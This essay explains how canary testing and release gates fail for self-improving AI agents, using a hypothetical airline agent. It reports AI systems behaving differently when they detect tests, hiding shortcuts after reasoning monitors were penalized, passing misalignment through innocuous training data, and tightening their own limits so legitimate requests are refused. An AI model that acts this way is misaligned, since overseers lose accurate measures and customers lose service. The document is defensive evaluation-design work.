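The agent can tighten its limits by itself but not loosen them, so small restrictions build up. If it cut its refund limit by 10% after every near miss, ten near misses would reduce the limit from $200 to about $70. To prevent this, the airline could test each tightening by replaying legitimate requests, and reject the change if the agent newly refuses more than a set number of them.

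The airline could also make each automatic tightening expire after a week unless a person extends it. The agent would then return to a limit that a person had already approved, so it would gain no new permission. But the attack that prompted the tightening might still be going on, so the airline should alert someone before the old limit returns.

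## Where repeated self-improvement breaks canary testing

A canary test compares one change with the version before it. An AI system that keeps improving itself produces a long series of changes, each built on the last, and may also help to write, test or grade the next one. This makes seven assumptions behind canary testing less reliable. They don't always hold for ordinary software either, so several of the remedies are old.

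### Faults appear within the test window

In its guidance on canary testing, Google gives 20 releases a day as an example of continuous deployment. At that rate, a company that runs one canary at a time, as Google recommends, can run each for at most 72 minutes.

Some faults take far longer than that to appear, even in ordinary software. Microsoft's July update ran for over three months before a defect in it took down Microsoft 365. Frequent releases make this worse. If a fault needs conditions that occur at random about once a day, a 72-minute canary has a 5% chance of encountering them. For conditions that occur once a week, the chance is 0.7%. If the airline's bookings peak for two hours each evening, at most three of the day's 20 canaries will overlap the peak.

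Self-improvement also makes faults harder to trace. If a fault appears a week after the change that caused it, the agent has made another 140 changes by then, some of them built on the faulty one. An operator who can recreate the failure can still find its source by testing the version from halfway through the week, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This takes at most eight tests, but it works only if the old versions still run with the current tools.

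A fault in a model's weights can stay hidden until someone changes a setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model was set to reason before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

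Suppose the airline's agent retrains itself in March and passes every test with reasoning on. In April it turns reasoning off to save time, and its answers get worse. The April change will look like the cause, although it only exposed the damage from March. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning on and off. His experiment used deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

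A more general remedy is to run a slow test alongside the fast ones. The airline could keep 1% of its customers on last week's version and compare them with everyone else. This gives faults a week to appear, although it tests all 140 changes together. The slow test also overlaps with the short canaries, so the airline would have to use separate groups of customers for each.

### The system does not respond to being tested

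Most programs run the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, but there are exceptions. The compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025 came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on, and Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution only during them.

AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests. Depending on the model, they rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

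Models also say unprompted that they suspect they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour its developers don't want. The model voiced awareness of such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. These figures may understate the model's awareness because they count only what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined had internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

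It's less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. But one model suspected a test, considered refusing a hazardous task, and then did it anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports an earlier finding that artificially raising or lowering a model's awareness of tests changes its safety-related behaviour, but the direction varies by model. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

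Repeated self-improvement could strengthen this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose one version of the airline's agent mishandles 2% of bookings in both tests and real use, while another mishandles 1% in tests and 4% in real use. A gate that relies on prepared tests will keep the second version, and the next change will build on it.

A canary has an advantage here because its customers are real. It loses some of that advantage if the agent can read its own version label or the release schedule, so the airline should hide both from the agent. The airline should also keep checking a random sample of bookings after the full release. If the same version's error rate jumps once the canary ends, the agent may have behaved differently because it was being tested, though a change in customers could also explain the jump.

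The best remedy for tests before release is to make them resemble real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which the new model continues real conversations with identifying details removed. With simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at no more than 2.6 times the rate in real traffic. Developers can also measure the gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during real use, and warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

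### The change leaves the measure intact

A change can damage the measure used to judge it. In ordinary software, a programmer who renames an error code may make those errors disappear from a chart. The airline's agent did something similar when it combined four booking steps into one and lost the records of near misses.

Training also creates a problem because it pushes a model towards whatever earns a good score, including behaviour that only looks good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

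Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Fell 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating. But if the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). A canary test that counted explicit mentions of shortcuts would have favoured the later version.

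This was a small run that was not used in any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Kaplan cites an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues that penalised a model whenever a monitor detected misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

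Google's remedy is to avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The airline could likewise score its agent on the bookings in its database and use the agent's explanations only for monitoring. This protects the explanations only while no reward or promotion depends on them. If the airline starts rejecting every change whose explanations look suspicious, its agent will gradually come to write explanations that don't look suspicious.

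### The baseline stays fixed

A canary test uses the current version as its control, so the standard changes with every release. Suppose the airline tolerates a drop of half a percentage point in successful bookings because it can't reliably detect a smaller one. Over 40 releases, the success rate could fall by 20 points without any release failing its test. A team that releases once a fortnight would take about a year and a half to lose that much, and someone would probably notice. An agent that makes 20 changes a day could cause the same drop in two days.

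Twenty points is the worst case. If small gains are as common as small losses, they will mostly cancel out. But if the agent is also rewarded for speed, it may repeatedly give up a little accuracy for a faster answer, and those losses will add up.

The airline should compare each version with a fixed reference version as well as with the current one, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. The comparison with the reference version also needs far fewer bookings, because accumulated losses are larger. If 90% of bookings normally succeed, an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 58,000 bookings per version, compared with about 60 for a 20-point drop.

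An average score can still hide changes in individual traits. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan measured seven traits in models after harmful training. Self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted clearly, but the overall score didn't move. The airline therefore needs a separate limit for each ability it wants to protect. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, which shows how large a real change has to be before the test can detect it.

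The reference version eventually goes out of date, for example when the airline changes its baggage rules. If the airline adopts the latest version as the new reference, later tests will not count the losses so far. Lonkar would require the new reference to pass a test against the old one, with its own limit on losses. The largest possible total loss is then the sum of these limits plus the loss allowed against the current reference. If the airline allows a loss of two points against the current reference and one point at each replacement, the total loss after four replacements is at most six points. The sum is valid only if every test measures the same ability on the same mix of tasks.

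### Errors do not accumulate

The airline could fix its baseline and still let through an occasional serious mistake. If each release has a 1% chance of passing a bad change, the chance that at least one gets through in 100 releases is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 20 releases a day, the airline would make 100 releases in five days. To keep the chance below 5% over those releases, it would have to reduce the risk per release to about 0.05%.

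Such faults accumulate in ordinary software too, but people keep finding and repairing them. At 20 releases a day, the airline would let through one bad change every five days on average. If its staff take ten days to find and remove each one, about two will be live at any time.

Self-improvement can upset this balance. A bad rule may make the agent worse at writing or checking later rules, which would raise the 1%. Changes that are harmless alone can also interfere with one another, which may be why GPT-5.6 Luna lost its lead as its rules grew from 13 to 70.

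Reusing the same tests raises the risk. Suppose the agent tries 100 new wordings of its instructions on the same 500 tasks, and none of them makes a difference to customers on average. Each will still, by chance, help on some tasks and hurt on others. If the true success rate is 70%, the scores will typically vary by about two points, and the best of the 100 will score about 75%. The agent keeps that wording and starts the next 100 attempts from it. Its test score can keep rising because it is adapting to the quirks of those 500 tasks.

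Dwork and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. Standard statistical tests assume that someone chose the question before seeing the data, but here each new question depends on earlier answers. Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the reserved test data. If the reserved data roughly agree with the analyst's own data, the program reports only the analyst's result. If they disagree, it reports the reserved result with random noise added. Each answer then reveals little about the reserved data, so they stay useful for many more questions, though not indefinitely.

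Lonkar avoids reuse altogether by requiring fresh tasks for every change. His acceptance rule, proposed in November 2026, has five parts:

1. The agent finishes the change before anyone draws the tasks for the final test.
2. The change must improve at least one main objective by a minimum amount, compared with the current version.
3. It must not reduce any protected ability by more than a set amount, compared with the reference version.
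4. The tester also scores a separate sample with a more trusted method, such as human judges following a fixed procedure, and corrects for any generosity in the usual grader.
5. The change must satisfy every mandatory requirement, such as limits on permissions, and then pass a canary test.

For the second and third parts, the whole margin of error has to lie above the limit, not just the average. If the result is uncertain, the current version stays.

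The rule also divides a single error budget, say 5%, among all the changes the agent will ever propose. The jth change gets a share proportional to 1/j², so the tenth gets a hundredth of the first's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the budget lasts however many changes the agent proposes. If the rule's assumptions hold, the chance of ever accepting a change that breaks the limits on improvement or loss stays at or below 5%. The agent can't restart the count after a rejection or rollback.

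This protection needs a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's examples, with three measures and a change that clears each limit by ten percentage points, the first change needs about 85,000 observations per measure and the hundredth needs about 232,000. By the same formula, an agent that proposes 20 changes on its first day would need about nine million observations in total that day. Lonkar's formulas are deliberately cautious, and other methods could need fewer observations, but the airline would probably still have to test fewer changes.

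Lonkar tested the rule only in simulation. In one condition, the usual grader overrated each change by 25 points. Without the correction for generosity, the rule accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten changes, while the corrected rule accepted no harmful changes. However, when each sample had only 5,000 observations, the corrected rule accepted just 53% to 76% of the good changes, depending on how generous the grader was.

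In another simulation, the rule failed because the sample used for the correction underestimated the grader's error. The grader's scores were 25 points too high, but the estimate from the sample was only five. The rule then accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 series, although each sample had 100,000 observations. The airline could make this mistake if it calibrated its grader on simple bookings and then used it on complicated ones.

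### Rollback removes the fault

Rollback fails in ordinary software when a bad version has changed something outside itself, such as a database or a customer's ticket. For agents, Lonkar recommends being able to restore memory as well as configuration, and identifying irreversible actions in advance.

A self-improving system can also leave a fault in the training data it generates. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the training data never mentioned animals.

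The same thing happened with harmful traits. The researchers took numbers generated by a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of a set of open questions, while models trained on numbers from normal models almost never did.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. This fits the researchers' explanation that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject also pulls its weights towards the other's. Filtering can't easily prevent this, because the trait isn't in anything a reader or program would recognise as objectionable.

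Suppose version 7 of the airline's model has an unnoticed fault and writes training examples for version 8. The airline finds the fault and restores version 6. If version 7's examples stay in the training set, the fault could return in version 9, even though the examples look harmless.

The airline should therefore record which version generated each example, so that when it withdraws a version, it can delete that version's examples and retrain any later model that learned from them. Retraining becomes expensive if several versions have built on one another. Generating the examples with a model from a different family would largely block the hidden route, but ordinary mistakes in the examples would still get through.

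### The judge is independent of the judged

Ken Thompson described a classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler so that it secretly added a password of his own whenever it compiled the login program. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it also inserted the code for adding the password and the code for copying these changes. Thompson could then remove every trace from the compiler's source code. Anyone could read the clean source and build a new compiler from it, but the old compiler would put the changes back.

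A model that trains or grades its successor may also pass on a fault, even if nobody planted it and the training code and data look clean, as the owl-loving model's numbers did. A grader that overlooks a certain kind of mistake will approve successors that make it, and one of those successors may become the next grader.

David Wheeler's reply to Thompson, which he set out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), uses a second compiler:

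1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final program with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler from the first step may run faster or slower than the suspect one, but it should translate any program in the same way, because both came from the same source code. The final program should match the suspect compiler exactly if the suspect is clean, and differ if it contains a hidden trick. The second compiler can be slow, so long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't contain the same trick. Wheeler successfully applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and it exposed a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk. A match shows only that a program corresponds to its source code, so people still have to check that the source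 is safe.

The airline could use Wheeler's method on the tools that build its harness if the same inputs always produce the same program. It can't use the method on a model's weights, because training rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, and a model trained with another judge would differ anyway. The closest substitute is to have a judge from a different model family grade some of the same changes. If the two judges normally disagree about 4% of changes and this rises to 9% after one of them is retrained, someone should investigate before using the new judge.

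An imperfect judge can still be useful if it stays the same. Kaplan points out that a judge's errors cancel when it makes the same ones about the old and new versions. This doesn't help if the change affects only something the judge can't recognise. The errors may also no longer cancel if the company upgrades the judge halfway through the comparison, so the airline should keep an old judge available and regrade the reference version whenever it adopts a new one.

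### Are small changes safer?

There is a good argument for letting a system change itself often. Google points out that frequent releases contain fewer changes, which makes each release easier to roll back, and that fixes reach users sooner. DORA criticises slow approvals for similar reasons. On this view, an agent that changes one rule at a time is safer than one that releases 100 changes together.

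The 63% figure doesn't refute this. If each of 100 changes has a 1% chance of being bad and getting through, putting them all in one release leaves the same 63% chance that at least one does, and makes the bad change harder to find. Bundling does reduce other risks, because the airline's half-point tolerance would apply once instead of 100 times, the canary could run for days, and the agent would use up its tests more slowly.

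Small, frequent changes are therefore safer when faults appear quickly and the operator can remove one change without affecting the others. The airline also has to find faults faster than the agent adds them, and the changes must not alter the tests or permissions. The round-trip rule could meet these conditions if the airline checks each booking for both flights the same day. Retraining the model on even a few of its own conversations would not meet them, because the airline can't remove one lesson from the weights or easily tell what else the model has learned.

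Even for booking rules, the airline would need to test the combined effect of the changes. It could release small changes throughout the week, then compare the latest version with the reference version on fresh tasks, including simulated peak traffic and deliberate attacks. This single large test would cover 140 changes and could use a judge that the agent has never been able to influence. If the latest version failed, the agent would stop changing itself until the airline found the cause.
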